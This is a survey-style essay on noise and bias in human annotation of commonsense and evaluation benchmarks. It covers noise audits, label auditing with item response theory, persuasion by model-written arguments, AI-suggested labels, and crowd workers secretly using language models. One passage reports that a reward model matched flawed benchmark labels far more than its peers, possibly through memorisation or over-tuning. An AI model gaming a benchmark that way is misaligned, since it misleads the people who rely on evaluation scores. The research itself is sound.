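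The modified measure meets that requirement, but it can also be zero when the annotators disagree on every prompt. Suppose the six annotators agree on half of the prompts and split three to three on the rest. The SD within each prompt is either 0 or 0.5, and modified pattern noise is 0.25, the highest possible value. If they split three to three on every prompt, all the SDs are 0.5 and the measure falls to 0. Kejriwal and colleagues acknowledge that uniform disagreement gives a low value, and they expect the residual to be large in that case.

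The residual is the better measure of pattern noise. One of the book's examples of pattern noise is a judge who is harsh in general but lenient towards white-collar criminals. The residual captures this kind of departure from a judge's usual level in particular cases. When every annotator labels every prompt, level noise squared plus the residual equals the average variance within prompts, so these two terms already include all the disagreement. Adding modified pattern noise counts some of it twice. Leaving it out gives 0.25 to 0.28 for the eight datasets, instead of 0.33 to 0.36.

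Kejriwal and colleagues also describe the residual as roughly equal to level noise, but the residual is a variance and level noise is a standard deviation. The square root of the residual is 0.22 to 0.27, about four to twelve times the level noise in seven of the eight datasets. Annotators therefore differed much more over particular prompts than in their general readiness to say yes.

These figures imply that two annotators gave different labels to a prompt 15% to 19% of the time, and that Fleiss' kappa was between 0.61 and 0.68. This kappa is well above the 0.41 that West and colleagues reported for their crowd workers. The TG-CSR annotators were few and closely connected, and their yes and no labels were more evenly balanced, both of which tend to raise kappa.

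### How far the labels moved the scores

According to Kejriwal and colleagues, noise can change estimates of human accuracy by almost 10 percent and of ChatGPT's accuracy by more than 4 percent. They estimated human accuracy by comparing each annotator with the majority of the others. It was generally above 85% in the laboratory and above 90% among crowd workers. The "almost 10 percent" seems to come from the width of the confidence intervals, which was mostly 6 to 10 points in the laboratory. For crowd workers, it was usually about 15 points.

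The number of items alone would explain those widths. Someone who is right 90% of the time has a margin of error of 3.4 points either way on 300 prompts and 7.6 points on 60 sentences, even if every reference label is correct. To isolate the effect of the labels, researchers need to score the same answers against different sets of labels.

Kejriwal and colleagues drew 100 sentences from each level of crowd agreement and scored ChatGPT's answers against both the new majority labels and ComVE's original labels.

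| Crowd vote | Sentences out of 2,000 | ChatGPT's accuracy, new labels | ChatGPT's accuracy, released labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 1,249 | 95% | 95% |
| 4 to 1 | 497 | 90% | 86% |
| 3 to 2 | 254 | 70% | 76% |

The new labels raised one score by four points and lowered another by six. Weighted by the number of sentences of each kind, ChatGPT's overall accuracy is 90.6% with the new labels and 90.4% with the released ones. The choice of labels therefore barely changed its overall accuracy, though it might matter more for a benchmark with many disputed items or when comparing two models with nearly equal scores.

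Accuracy fell much more between the unanimous sentences and the closely split ones, but this is weak evidence that ChatGPT struggled with the split ones. Suppose 60% of all possible workers would call a certain sentence plausible. A majority of five would then call it plausible only 68% of the time, so a model that always gave the wider majority's answer would score about 68% on such sentences, close to the 70% that ChatGPT scored on the closely split ones.

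Some labels may also have changed because the question changed. "A dog plays volleyball" may be the less sensible sentence of a pair and still seem plausible on its own, so the released label and the new one could both be right.

### Common sense as shared belief

Nguyen and colleagues (the team with Watts and Whiting, not the CANDLE team) do not rely on correct labels. They treat a belief as common sense if people hold it and know that others hold it too. Their 2,046 participants, nearly all in the United States, each judged 50 statements, which gave about 23 judgements per statement. About 29% of the statements came from ConceptNet and ATOMIC, and the rest from sources such as news, campaign emails, books of aphorisms and the participants' own writing.

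A statement's score is the square root of its consensus times its awareness. *Consensus* is 2 × |share who agree − 0.5|, which is 0 for an even split and 1 when everyone gives the same answer. *Awareness* is the share of people who correctly predict the majority's view. For "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 of 22 people agreed and 21 expected most others to agree, so consensus was 0.73, awareness was 0.95 and the score was 0.83.

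Nguyen and colleagues also score each person and model on how often they share the majority's view and how often they predict it. The median person scored 79.4%. When the researchers compared each model with each person on that person's 50 statements, 25 of the 35 models fell below the human median. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, beat 64.5% of people, while Claude 3 Opus beat about a third. Most of the models date from 2022 to 2024, so these ranks are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

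A model can also score low without lacking knowledge. The set includes facts such as "A ball is round", but also opinions such as "Governments should offer a path to citizenship for millions of illegal immigrants". Half of the participants were Democrats and a quarter were Republicans, so another sample might have produced a different majority on some political statements. Almost all the models scored higher when Nguyen and colleagues counted only factual statements, which suggests that the overall ranking partly reflects opinions and the interpretation of aphorisms.

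Nguyen and colleagues also used each model's probability of answering yes to predict the human statement scores. The best correlation was 0.43, compared with a human reliability of 0.60. They measured this reliability by repeatedly splitting the participants into two random halves and averaging the correlations between the two halves' scores.

That 0.60 is the reliability of scores from half of the participants, but the models were compared with scores from all of them. The Spearman-Brown formula puts the reliability of the full sample at about 0.75 (2 × 0.60 / 1.60). The reliability ceiling is the square root of this, about 0.87, and the best model reached about 50% of it. Treating 0.60 as the reliability of the full sample would give a ceiling of only 0.77 and overstate the model's share as 56%. These numbers are approximate because the formula is for simple averages, and the commonsense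 score is more complicated. With 23 raters, for example, a statement that divides the population evenly would get an average consensus of about 0.17, because small samples rarely split evenly.

Many models did poorly on this test partly because they answered with probabilities close to 0 or 1, even for statements that divided people. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.13. Nguyen and colleagues also trained a regression to predict the human scores from all 35 models' scores. It explained 36% of the variance in those scores for statements it had not seen, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.60, or about 69% of the ceiling. The models together therefore contain more information about what people agree on than any one model's yes-or-no probabilities show.

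### Error, ambiguity and real differences

Annotators may disagree because someone made a mistake, because the item has more than one reading, or because people who read it the same way hold different views. A worker who marks "He drinks milk" implausible probably chose the wrong answer by mistake. "The number of people that can sleep in a small tent is 2" is ambiguous, since it could mean exactly two or up to two. People who understand "80% of success is showing up" the same way can still disagree about whether it is true.

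More raters will outvote random mistakes, and clearer wording can remove ambiguity, but neither will remove a real difference of opinion. Researchers can tell mistakes from real differences of opinion by asking the same people again, because a rater will usually correct a slip but will repeat a settled view. If adding a sentence of context makes the raters agree, the item was probably ambiguous.

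The noise audit did not include such a test. The TG-CSR annotators judged nearly the same content in both formats, though, and Santos and colleagues released each person's labels, so anyone could count how often an annotator rated an answer a good fit and then marked the matching sentence false. Some of these contradictions would come from the change of format, so the count would be a rough upper limit on careless errors.

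The ComVE votes already show that slips do not explain all the disagreement. If everyone knew the right answer and each label had a 9% chance of being a slip, the 2,000 sentences would get about 1,249 unanimous votes, 617 four-to-one votes and 134 three-to-two votes. The real numbers were 1,249, 497 and 254, so three-to-two votes were almost twice as common as slips alone would make them. If sentences were assigned to workers at random, the expected numbers would be the same even if some workers were more careless than others. Some sentences must therefore have been harder or more open to dispute than others.

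Eichel and Schulte im Walde (2024), in *A Dataset for Physical and Abstract Plausibility and Sources of Human Disagreement*, looked for the kinds of statement that annotators disagree about. They took 1,080 triples from Wikipedia sentences, such as "law prohibits discrimination", and made another 1,080, such as "humour requires merger", by replacing two of the three words in a triple at random. They sought ten ratings for each triple on a scale from 1 (implausible) to 5 (plausible). Workers had to move a slider off the middle, so they could not stay neutral. After quality checks, 1,733 triples remained, averaging 8.9 ratings each.

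| Source of the triple | At least 70% said plausible | At least 70% said implausible | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 622 (72%) | 11 (1%) | 229 (27%) |
| Random replacement | 309 (35%) | 46 (5%) | 516 (59%) |

Workers disagreed more about the altered triples, and very few of these got a clear "implausible" verdict. Workers spotted implausibility more easily when the words were concrete, and more often accepted triples made of abstract words as plausible. Eichel and Schulte im Walde suggest that concrete words call up a stable mental picture, so it is obvious that rain cannot break a belly. Abstract words leave more room for interpretation, and a cooperative reader can imagine a situation in which humour requires a merger. A crowd may therefore accept a vague, abstract generated triple that it would reject if the same mistake involved a cat or a chair.

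The filtering may have exaggerated the workers' preference for "plausible". Eichel and Schulte im Walde removed workers who rated more than 75% of their Wikipedia triples implausible, but had no matching rule for workers who rated nearly everything plausible. Hidden test items should have caught some of those workers. Like Gordon and colleagues, they also removed workers who agreed too little with the others, which can exclude careful workers who disagree with the majority.

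The finding that 43% of all triples had no clear majority is also hard to interpret alone. Of all the ratings, 69% were on the plausible side. If every rating had been a random draw with that probability, between 44% and 62% of triples would have reached a 70% majority for plausible, depending on whether they had eight, nine or ten ratings. The actual figure, 54%, is within that range. The difference between the Wikipedia triples and the altered ones is much better evidence that workers were responding to the content.

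### Finding wrong labels from models' answers

Relabelling a large benchmark is expensive, so it helps to know which items to check first. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used the answers of 114 models to find suspicious labels among 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and preferences between chatbot responses, but not commonsense.

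Item response theory was developed for human exams. It estimates how difficult each question is and how able each test-taker is from the same set of answers. In the version that Land and Bikel used, the probability that a model gives the benchmark's answer is

c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Very weak models match the label with probability c, and very strong ones with probability d.

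Stronger models match the label more often than weaker ones on a sound item, but less often when the label is wrong, because they are more likely to find the real answer. Land and Bikel fitted each item once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0, and flagged the item if d = 0 fitted better. Li's filter for questions drawn from Wikidata used a simpler form of the same idea.

The method flagged 874 items, about 5% of those analysed. Excluding items with no clear answer, 95% of the 200 most suspicious were mislabelled. Of all 874, 81% were either mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. A simpler method, counting how many of the ten strongest models rejected the label, did nearly as well, with 91.5% for its top 200.

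These percentages depend on GPT-5.4, which decided whether each label was wrong after reading other models' arguments. A mistake that strong models share could therefore cause an item to be flagged and then cause GPT-5.4 to confirm the flag. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models barely changed the ranking, but this does not rule out errors that the other models share with it. Land and Bikel also reviewed the most strongly flagged items by hand, and they describe the result as a queue for review, not a set of corrected labels.

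They found three recurring kinds of problem. The most common came from mechanical rules for building benchmarks. RM-Bench, for example, tests whether models prefer style to substance by pairing a short response that has no planted error with a longer, better formatted one that has an error. But some of the short responses were useless. For a question about how to make escargot, the response labeled better was a one-sentence summary, and the one labeled worse was a full recipe with measurements and cooking times. The method flagged 32% of the items in RM-Bench's hardest chat section.

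Other errors were copied from older datasets. In one arithmetic problem, two neighbours each eat four apples a day, and the task is to find how many they eat in 30 days. The answer is 240, but the original dataset gave 150. The multiple-choice version kept 150 and did not include 240 as an option.

The remaining items had no single best answer. In one, the first paid hour of a carriage ride costs $15 and each later hour is "twice the cost". Three paid hours cost $75 if both later hours cost $30, or $105 if the price doubles every hour. In another, two of the options were the same answer with different formatting.

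Wrong labels can also help expose a model that has memorised a benchmark. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to score chatbot responses, matched 78% of the flagged preference labels, while similar models matched 38%. The labels may have been in its training data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to this kind of benchmark. Land and Bikel could not tell which, because the training data are not public.

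The method would be riskier to apply to commonsense because it assumes that more able models are more likely to be right. Even on expert-written science questions, it flagged six of 165 items that Land and Bikel treat as correctly labelled, apparently because strong models gave the same tempting wrong answer. Nguyen and colleagues found no significant relationship between a model's commonsense score and its popularity on a public ranking site. If the strongest models do not best match people's beliefs, the method could flag a label that correctly records what most people think.

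### Keeping every label or settling on one

Aroyo and Welty argued in 2015 that annotation relies on the myth that every item has one true answer, and that disagreement between annotators carries information about the item. Plank argued similarly in 2022 for keeping human label variation in datasets and evaluations. Nananukul, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *The plausibility machine commonsense (PMC) dataset*, had a crowd relabel the ComVE data because they consider plausibility subjective. They recommend graded labels from several people instead of a single "plausible" or "implausible".

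The argument is strongest for items like the dog playing volleyball. If 60% of people find the sentence plausible, a single majority label marks a model wrong for giving the answer that 40% of people would give. Keeping the full set of labels lets researchers score disputed items separately or check whether a model expresses suitable uncertainty. They can still compute a majority label from the full set, whereas keeping only the majority label loses the individual votes. Eichel and Schulte im Walde therefore published the individual ratings along with several ways of combining them.

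The case for settling on one answer is strongest when the item has a single correct answer. The two neighbours eat 240 apples, no matter how many annotators say 150. If 80% of raters believe that red enrages bulls, a dataset that keeps only the distribution of their answers will reward a model for sharing the misconception. Someone with good evidence should decide such cases and record the reason. Land and Bikel add that items without a stable best answer are poorly suited to ranking models but may still be useful for training, where noise averages out over many examples.

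The choice should therefore depend on what the label is for. Researchers need evidence and a decision to label a triple true or false, but they need the distribution of ratings to record how widely people accept it. Many commonsense datasets are used for both purposes, so it makes sense to publish every rating and add a checked answer where the question has one. The distribution is useful only if there are enough raters. With five ratings, the standard error of the share who agree can be as high as 22 percentage points, so five workers can show that a sentence may be disputed but cannot reliably distinguish 60% support from 80%.

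## Experiments and surveys on the raters themselves

Relabelling old items shows how much judgements vary, but seldom why. To find out what influences raters, researchers can keep the items the same and change the wording or what people read alongside them. If the ratings then change, the cause must be something other than the truth of the items.

### Arguments for and against an answer

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's arguments can change how plausible people find answers to commonsense questions. They took 100 questions from two benchmarks, Social IQA (about social situations) and CommonsenseQA (about everyday knowledge). For each question they kept the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was "bedroom".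 GPT-4o then wrote one argument for each answer and one against it. Its argument against "bedroom" was that people in many households share one.

Raters on Prolific, an online platform for research participants, scored the answers from 1 (impossible) through 3 (plausible) to 5 (very likely). Palta and colleagues collected five ratings of each answer with the supporting argument, five with the opposing one and five with both. They took the ratings without any argument from their earlier study.

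| Answers rated | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQA, correct | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social IQA, wrong | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| CommonsenseQA, correct | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| CommonsenseQA, wrong | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

Opposing arguments had the largest effect and lowered the ratings of correct answers from above "likely" to near "plausible", a drop of 1.39 points on Social IQA and 1.08 on CommonsenseQA. On Social IQA, people rated wrong answers with a supporting argument slightly higher than correct answers with an opposing one.

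The ratings without arguments came from different people, so these differences do not show that anyone changed their mind. The newer raters may also have been stricter. Palta and colleagues collected the ratings with supporting and opposing arguments in the same way, so comparing those two sets avoids this problem. Answers scored 0.6 to 1.1 points higher with a supporting argument than with an opposing one, which is a large effect on a five-point scale.

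Supporting arguments raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point but lowered those of correct answers by 0.26 and 0.44. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious fact is "plausible", readers take this as a hint that it is only plausible. Stricter raters could also explain part of the drop.

The paper also reports a "strong anchoring effect", because ratings tended to change less favourably for answers that had started higher. But the people who read the arguments had not given the earlier ratings, so they had no ratings of their own to anchor on. Chance would produce some of this pattern. If five raters happen to score an answer too high, the next five will probably score it lower, whatever they have read.

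Replacing people with language models would not solve the problem. Palta and colleagues had 17 models rate the same answers, and opposing arguments lowered the models' ratings of correct answers by about 1.1 to 1.7 points. This is a concern for methods like Land and Bikel's, in which GPT-5.4 was given other models' arguments before classifying a label as right or wrong. Showing people arguments for both sides still lowered their ratings of correct answers by 0.65 to 0.75 points. If raters see a model's explanation next to its triple, the acceptance rate partly measures how persuasive the explanation is.

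### Labels suggested by a model

A suggested answer can influence people even when no argument comes with it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a preregistered experiment (they recorded their hypotheses in advance) in which 410 people labelled excerpts from community conversations. The main set held 200 excerpts in which New Yorkers discussed COVID-19 vaccines and local support, with 20 possible labels such as "not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

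One group worked unaided. The others saw GPT-4's suggested labels as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as options already highlighted in the form.

The suggestions did not save time. Unaided people took 54 seconds per excerpt, and people with GPT-4's suggestions took 66 to 79. Those with suggestions also had to answer an extra question about how helpful they were, which may explain the whole difference. They reported understanding the task better and feeling more confident in their answers. However, they did no better on hidden questions that tested whether they had understood the task, so the extra confidence may have had little behind it. (In a smaller repeat with conversations from Boston, the paper contradicts itself about whether confidence rose.)

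The labels themselves changed a great deal. The table gives the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that the crowd also chose.

| Agreement required | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 people | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 people | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 people | 8% | 28–38% |

People followed the suggestions about as often when they knew the suggestions came from AI as when they didn't. The suggestions changed the labels enough to affect conclusions about the conversations. Unaided people applied the label "basing decisions on data" to four excerpts, while people who saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text applied it to 19. This personal motive for vaccination went from the rarest to one of the most common.

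Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of labels using F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against those from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the labels came from people who had seen Llama's suggestions. Each model's output was the same in both comparisons, so the scores rose because the model's suggestions had helped to shape the labels.

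The suggestions may have made the labels better, since people choosing among 20 labels on their own may overlook some that fit. We cannot rule this out because the experiment had no independent correct answers. Scoring Llama against the labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions would help test it. Llama's score should rise nearly as much as GPT-4's if the suggestions mainly helped people notice labels they had missed, but GPT-4's should rise more if people mainly copied. Higher agreement among the raters would not show which happened, since they may all have followed the same suggestion.

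A worker who judges a generated triple is in a similar position, because the model has already proposed an answer and the worker only has to approve it. Mixing in many false items, as Suresh and colleagues did when they tested models for NOVA, probably weakens the tendency to approve, because raters soon learn that much of what they see is wrong. Another safeguard is to ask some people the question itself, such as what X needs before going jogging, and have them answer it before they see the model's answer.

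### One label for several statements

Raters often give a single label to a whole text. In research on summaries, a summary is *faithful* if the source document supports everything in it, so one unsupported sentence should be enough to fail it. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, examined whether annotators apply this rule or pass a summary when most of it is right. (This is not the Zhang who built MedKGent.)

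The four benchmarks Zhang and colleagues studied had only one label per summary, so they had five open language models mark each sentence 1 (supported) or 0 (unsupported). They combined the marks in two ways. Taking the minimum applies the strict rule, under which any unsupported sentence gives the whole summary a 0. Taking the mean gives partial credit, so a summary with one unsupported sentence out of three scores 0.67. They then calculated which score correlated better with the benchmark's label.

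On two benchmarks, AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, the mean did better with all five models. The largest differences were 0.11 (0.18 against 0.07) and 0.12 (0.26 against 0.14). On the other two benchmarks, the mean did better with three of the five models, and most of the differences were small.

The minimum is at a disadvantage in this comparison because one sentence wrongly flagged by a model makes the minimum 0 but barely changes the mean. To check for such errors, an annotator judged 492 sentences by hand. The models disagreed with the annotator on roughly 10% to 29% of them, and Zhang and colleagues calculate that this is too few to explain the results.

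They also looked for summaries labeled "faithful" even though all five models had flagged a sentence. These made up 40% of the "faithful" summaries in AggreFact-Other, 14% in HaluEval, and 7% and 2% in the other two. A person checked 78 of the flagged sentences and found that 61 were unsupported. This is the most convincing part of the study because it shows, without relying on the correlations, that summaries with real errors had been labeled "faithful". Some of the errors, especially in HaluEval, were leftover website text such as navigation links, which a sensible reader might ignore.

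Annotators may not be averaging, though. Suppose they apply the strict rule but notice each error only 60% of the time. They would pass 40% of summaries with one error, 16% of those with two and 6% of those with three. Their labels would still track the share of good sentences, even though they never meant to give partial credit. Clearer instructions would help if annotators are averaging on purpose, but not if they are missing errors. Asking for a judgement on every sentence should help in both cases.

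For generated knowledge, this is a strong reason not to collect one truth label for a bundle of triples. Suppose raters judge sets of ten triples and errors are spread at random.

| Share of triples that are true | Sets accepted if all ten must be true | Sets accepted if at least six must be true |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | nearly 100% |
| 80% | 11% | 97% |

A lenient rater would hardly distinguish the two knowledge bases, although one has four times as many errors. A strict rater would distinguish them easily, but anyone who mistook the acceptance rates for precision would find them alarmingly low. Researchers cannot interpret the result unless they know which rule their raters used. A single label is fine for a quality of the whole set, such as whether a chain of actions is coherent.

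One triple can also contain several claims, for example that X feels sad and leaves school after failing an exam. Zhang and colleagues repeated their analysis on the separate claims within sentences from two other benchmarks, and the mean again did better with every model. Researchers should therefore split such triples before anyone rates them.

### Fluent and confident wording

Concern about raters who judge form instead of content is older than the current models. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021), Mechanical Turk workers read stories, news articles and recipes and guessed whether a person or a model had written each one. They were right 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time, no better than chance, when it was GPT-3. The GPT-3 figure is based on 1,950 judgements, so its margin of error is about two points. For both models,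 workers said the text was "definitely" human-written or "definitely" machine-written in about half of their answers.

The workers' explanations help explain this. Clark and colleagues coded 150 of them and found almost twice as many remarks about form, such as spelling and style, as about content. Some workers took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human writer and others as a sign of a machine. The most effective of three kinds of brief training raised accuracy to 55%. Recognising the author is a different task from judging truth, but people who look mainly at spelling and style are unlikely to notice a false statement in well-written prose.

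In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) had workers rate the same 200 human-written stories from 1 to 5 on several qualities on three different days, with new workers each day. The stories averaged 3.71 for relevance to the writing prompt on the first two days and 3.46 on the third. Stories by GPT-2 scored 3.44 in a separate task. A researcher who had only the third day's ratings would have concluded that GPT-2's stories were as relevant as the human-written ones. A few prolific workers rated more than half of the stories, so a change in those few, rather than the day itself, may have moved the average.

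The difference became clear when workers rated a human and a GPT-2 story for the same prompt together, with the human stories averaging 3.49 for relevance and the GPT-2 stories 2.70. Three English teachers saw the difference even though they rated the two kinds a week apart (3.82 against 2.54). This supports having the same raters judge generated and human-written items, preferably together.

Many workers had also barely read the stories. On average, 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story and its four questions. Amazon's time records did not show this, because workers could accept several tasks at once and let the clocks run. One worker with a recorded average of 360 seconds had actually spent an average of 22 seconds.

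The teachers were not perfectly consistent either. When two of them met to re-rate the stories they had disagreed on most, one or the other changed their own earlier rating in about 20% of cases because of honest mistakes. After discussion they agreed on 80% of the stories, and the remaining disagreements came from differences in strictness.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied the tone of the text by telling several models to answer cautiously or assertively, or giving them no instruction about tone. Crowd workers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked factual errors. The researchers checked a smaller sample themselves. The last column below shows the share of errors the crowd would have caught if every error it reported were real.

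| Tone of the answers | Answers with an error, according to the crowd | According to the researchers | Errors caught, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The crowd rated the assertive answers the most accurate and the cautious ones the least, while the researchers found the opposite. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per style, so their figures are less precise, and the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. They also knew what the study was about. But neither the small sample nor this knowledge can explain why the crowd missed most of the errors in answers the model wrote without instructions about tone.

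Hosking and colleagues also found direct evidence of a halo effect. Workers marked an answer as less factual when it was shown next to the wrong question, although the instructions were to judge the facts regardless of the question.

Triples vary less in tone than free text, because researchers usually turn them all into sentences with the same templates. Tone is more likely to be a problem in collections of full sentences, such as MANGO, and in comparisons between a model's polished sentences and people's hurried ones. Using one program to reword both sets would remove some of the difference, provided that it keeps words like "sometimes", which are part of the claim.

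### A crowd study with better results

Crowd ratings can be more dependable than these studies suggest. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for documents and then writes an answer from them. They collected 47,320 judgements from 420 Prolific workers on answers that people and GPT-4o wrote from retrieved web passages, and concluded that crowd judgements are reliable if researchers control for the workers' competence.

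Gienapp and colleagues had five workers compare each pair of answers to the same question and choose the better one on each of seven qualities, such as which covered more aspects of the topic. They rejected anyone who finished 15 pairs in under ten minutes, and used a method called MACE to estimate each worker's competence from the pattern of judgments, much as the Dawid-Skene model does.

Krippendorff's alpha was initially 0.19. It rose to 0.41 after they removed roughly the least competent quarter of the workers, and to 0.48 after they also dropped the fifth of the pairs on which workers mostly failed to reach a majority. In a small trial where workers scored answers one at a time, alpha was 0.21 even after the correction for competence. Comparing answers therefore seems to have raised agreement considerably, as it did for Karpinska and colleagues.

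However, part of the rise in agreement from 0.19 to 0.48 was inevitable. MACE, like Dawid-Skene, tends to rate dissenters as incompetent, and removing them raises agreement, as does excluding pairs without a majority. Three of the researchers judged 30 pairs, but they chose pairs that had divided the crowd, and they could not agree on them either. Their disagreement suggests that these pairs were hard, but it is little evidence of whether the crowd was right about the others.

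Gienapp and colleagues did not ask about factual correctness, because judging it requires comparing an answer with its sources in detail. For "topical correctness", they asked raters which response better answers the query, and a rater can choose a false answer on that basis. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Hosking and colleagues. Crowds may be good at choosing the clearer or fuller of two texts and still be poor at finding errors in either.

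The same design would suit some questions about triples, such as which of two uses for a bucket is more typical, or which of two customs is more distinctive of a country. But comparisons can only rank triples, not measure their precision, because both triples in a pair may be false.

### Whether a person answered at all

All of this assumes that the ratings came from people. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research abstracts. (This West did not work on ATOMIC-10x.) They used the workers' keystrokes and a classifier trained to recognise model-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. They warn that the task suited language models well, so the figure may not apply to other tasks.

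*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a later measurement from 2025, in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions. The two figures do not show a trend, because the earlier one is an estimate for a single task and the later one depends on what people were willing to admit. The paper also cites Westwood (2025), who found that model-written responses can pass standard quality checks and that software agents can complete whole surveys without a person.

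Their own survey, which ran from August 2025 to March 2026, asked 155 researchers about crowd work. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds, 44 had noticed responses from language models. Among those with more than five years of experience, 60% had. These figures count only researchers who noticed such responses, and don't measure the share of workers or answers involved. People worried about the problem may also have been more likely to take part. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in the survey itself.

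These figures all concern written answers, and none of the studies measured how often raters consult a model before they click "plausible". Raters are probably less tempted to do so than when writing answers, because pasting a triple into a chatbot takes longer than clicking. They may be more tempted when the task is hard, such as when they must search for evidence or judge unfamiliar customs. An agent that completes the whole form removes the extra effort of pasting.

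The human-written side of a comparison is at greater risk. Suppose that raters accept 90% of triples written by people and 80% of those written by a model. If workers secretly copied 40% of the "human" triples from a similar model, raters would accept only 86% of that set. The measured gap would shrink from ten points to six, making the model seem closer to human performance than it is.

### When a model supplied the labels

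When workers secretly use models, they also distort tests that score a model by how often it matches human labels. Suppose that workers answer yes-or-no questions correctly 85% of the time and model A does so 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. Model A and the workers will then agree on 71% of the questions (0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15). If 40% of the "human" labels come from model A, it matches all of those, and its score rises to 83%.

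A more accurate model can then score lower than model A. If model B is right 90% of the time, it matches 78% of the workers' own labels but only 74% of those copied from model A, or 76% overall. Model A scores about six points higher, despite making twice as many mistakes. The gap would be smaller if B tended to make the same mistakes as A.

This loop is tighter than the one in West and colleagues' critic, and harder to notice because researchers believe they have an independent human standard. A majority vote offers limited protection. If each of three workers has a 40% chance of copying the same model, at least two will copy it on 35% of items, and the model's answer will become the label.

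The usual quality checks would also make labels copied from a language model look more reliable. Copying raises agreement, as any shared mistake does, and Dawid-Skene and MACE would tend to give the copied labels more weight. Hidden items with known answers catch careless people, but a good language model will probably pass them more reliably than a tired person.

### What countermeasures can do

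Of the 44 researchers in the survey who had noticed model-written answers, 41 had expected them and 31 had taken precautions. About two thirds of those 31 had warned workers not to use language models. Warnings are easy to give and make the rule clear, but Velutharambath and colleagues point out that they may also give workers the idea of using a model. About a third of the 31 had disabled copying and pasting. This makes cheating on a written task more tedious, but it does little to prevent cheating on ratings, where workers have no text to paste back.

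Detecting model use afterwards is unreliable. Researchers most often relied on a seemingly AI-like style and unusually fast answers. Whether a style indicates AI is a matter of opinion, and automatic detectors get much worse when someone rewords the text. Mistakes also hurt workers, since 17 of the 44 researchers had rejected submissions they suspected of involving AI. Speed is a better reason to exclude a response, because someone who answers too fast to have read the question has not done the task, whether or not they used a model. Neither sign would catch a worker who takes a normal amount of time and clicks the answer a chatbot gives.

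Watching people work is more effective for writing than for rating, because a recording of someone rating holds only clicks and pauses, which are easier to fake. Gienapp and colleagues paid 34 people to write answers and told them beforehand that they would be monitored. Software saved the text every 300 milliseconds, and the researchers replayed every session to look for sudden jumps in the text or typing without corrections. They had 86 answers written again because the originals failed checks for spam or writing tools. The final collection has 903 answers.

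Researchers could also plant items that current models get wrong and most people get right. Workers who repeatedly give the model's wrong answer would stand out. Such items are becoming harder to find, and a set that works this year may fail with the next model, so researchers would have to test the items before each study.

The surest protection is to know the raters, as with a small in-house group or a supervised session. This need not cost much more. Karpinska and colleagues paid about $144 to have crowd workers rate 200 stories and $187.50 to have the three teachers do it. The drawback is a narrower range of people, which matters a great deal for questions about what a population believes and much less for checking a museum's opening date. Even known raters can use a model at home, and honest raters under supervision can still trust a claim because it is worded confidently.

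Influence from suggestions and arguments is easier to deal with, because researchers decide what raters see. They can collect a first judgement before showing anything written by a model, and record any later change. If raters need the model's help to work through a large collection, researchers can give a random sample of items to people who work without it. Schroeder and colleagues needed their unaided group to discover that GPT-4, which scored 0.79 against labels from aided raters, scored 0.47 against labels from unaided raters.

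## Statistical tests of whether a model can replace a human annotator

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so many researchers let a language model do most of the judging. They usually defend this by pointing out that the model agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another, but this defense is weakened because the two agreement figures often measure different things.

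If three people each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, any two of them agree on 68% of the questions. A model that is correct 75% of the time, also with independent mistakes, agrees with their majority vote on 70%, because the vote is right more often than any one person. The model therefore looks slightly better than the people, although it is less accurate than each of them. It would agree with any one person on only 65% of the questions. Majority votes can also make a model look worse than it is, if each person is compared with a vote that includes their own answer. Each person agrees with that vote 84% of the time, but an equally accurate outsider would agree with it only 74% of the time.

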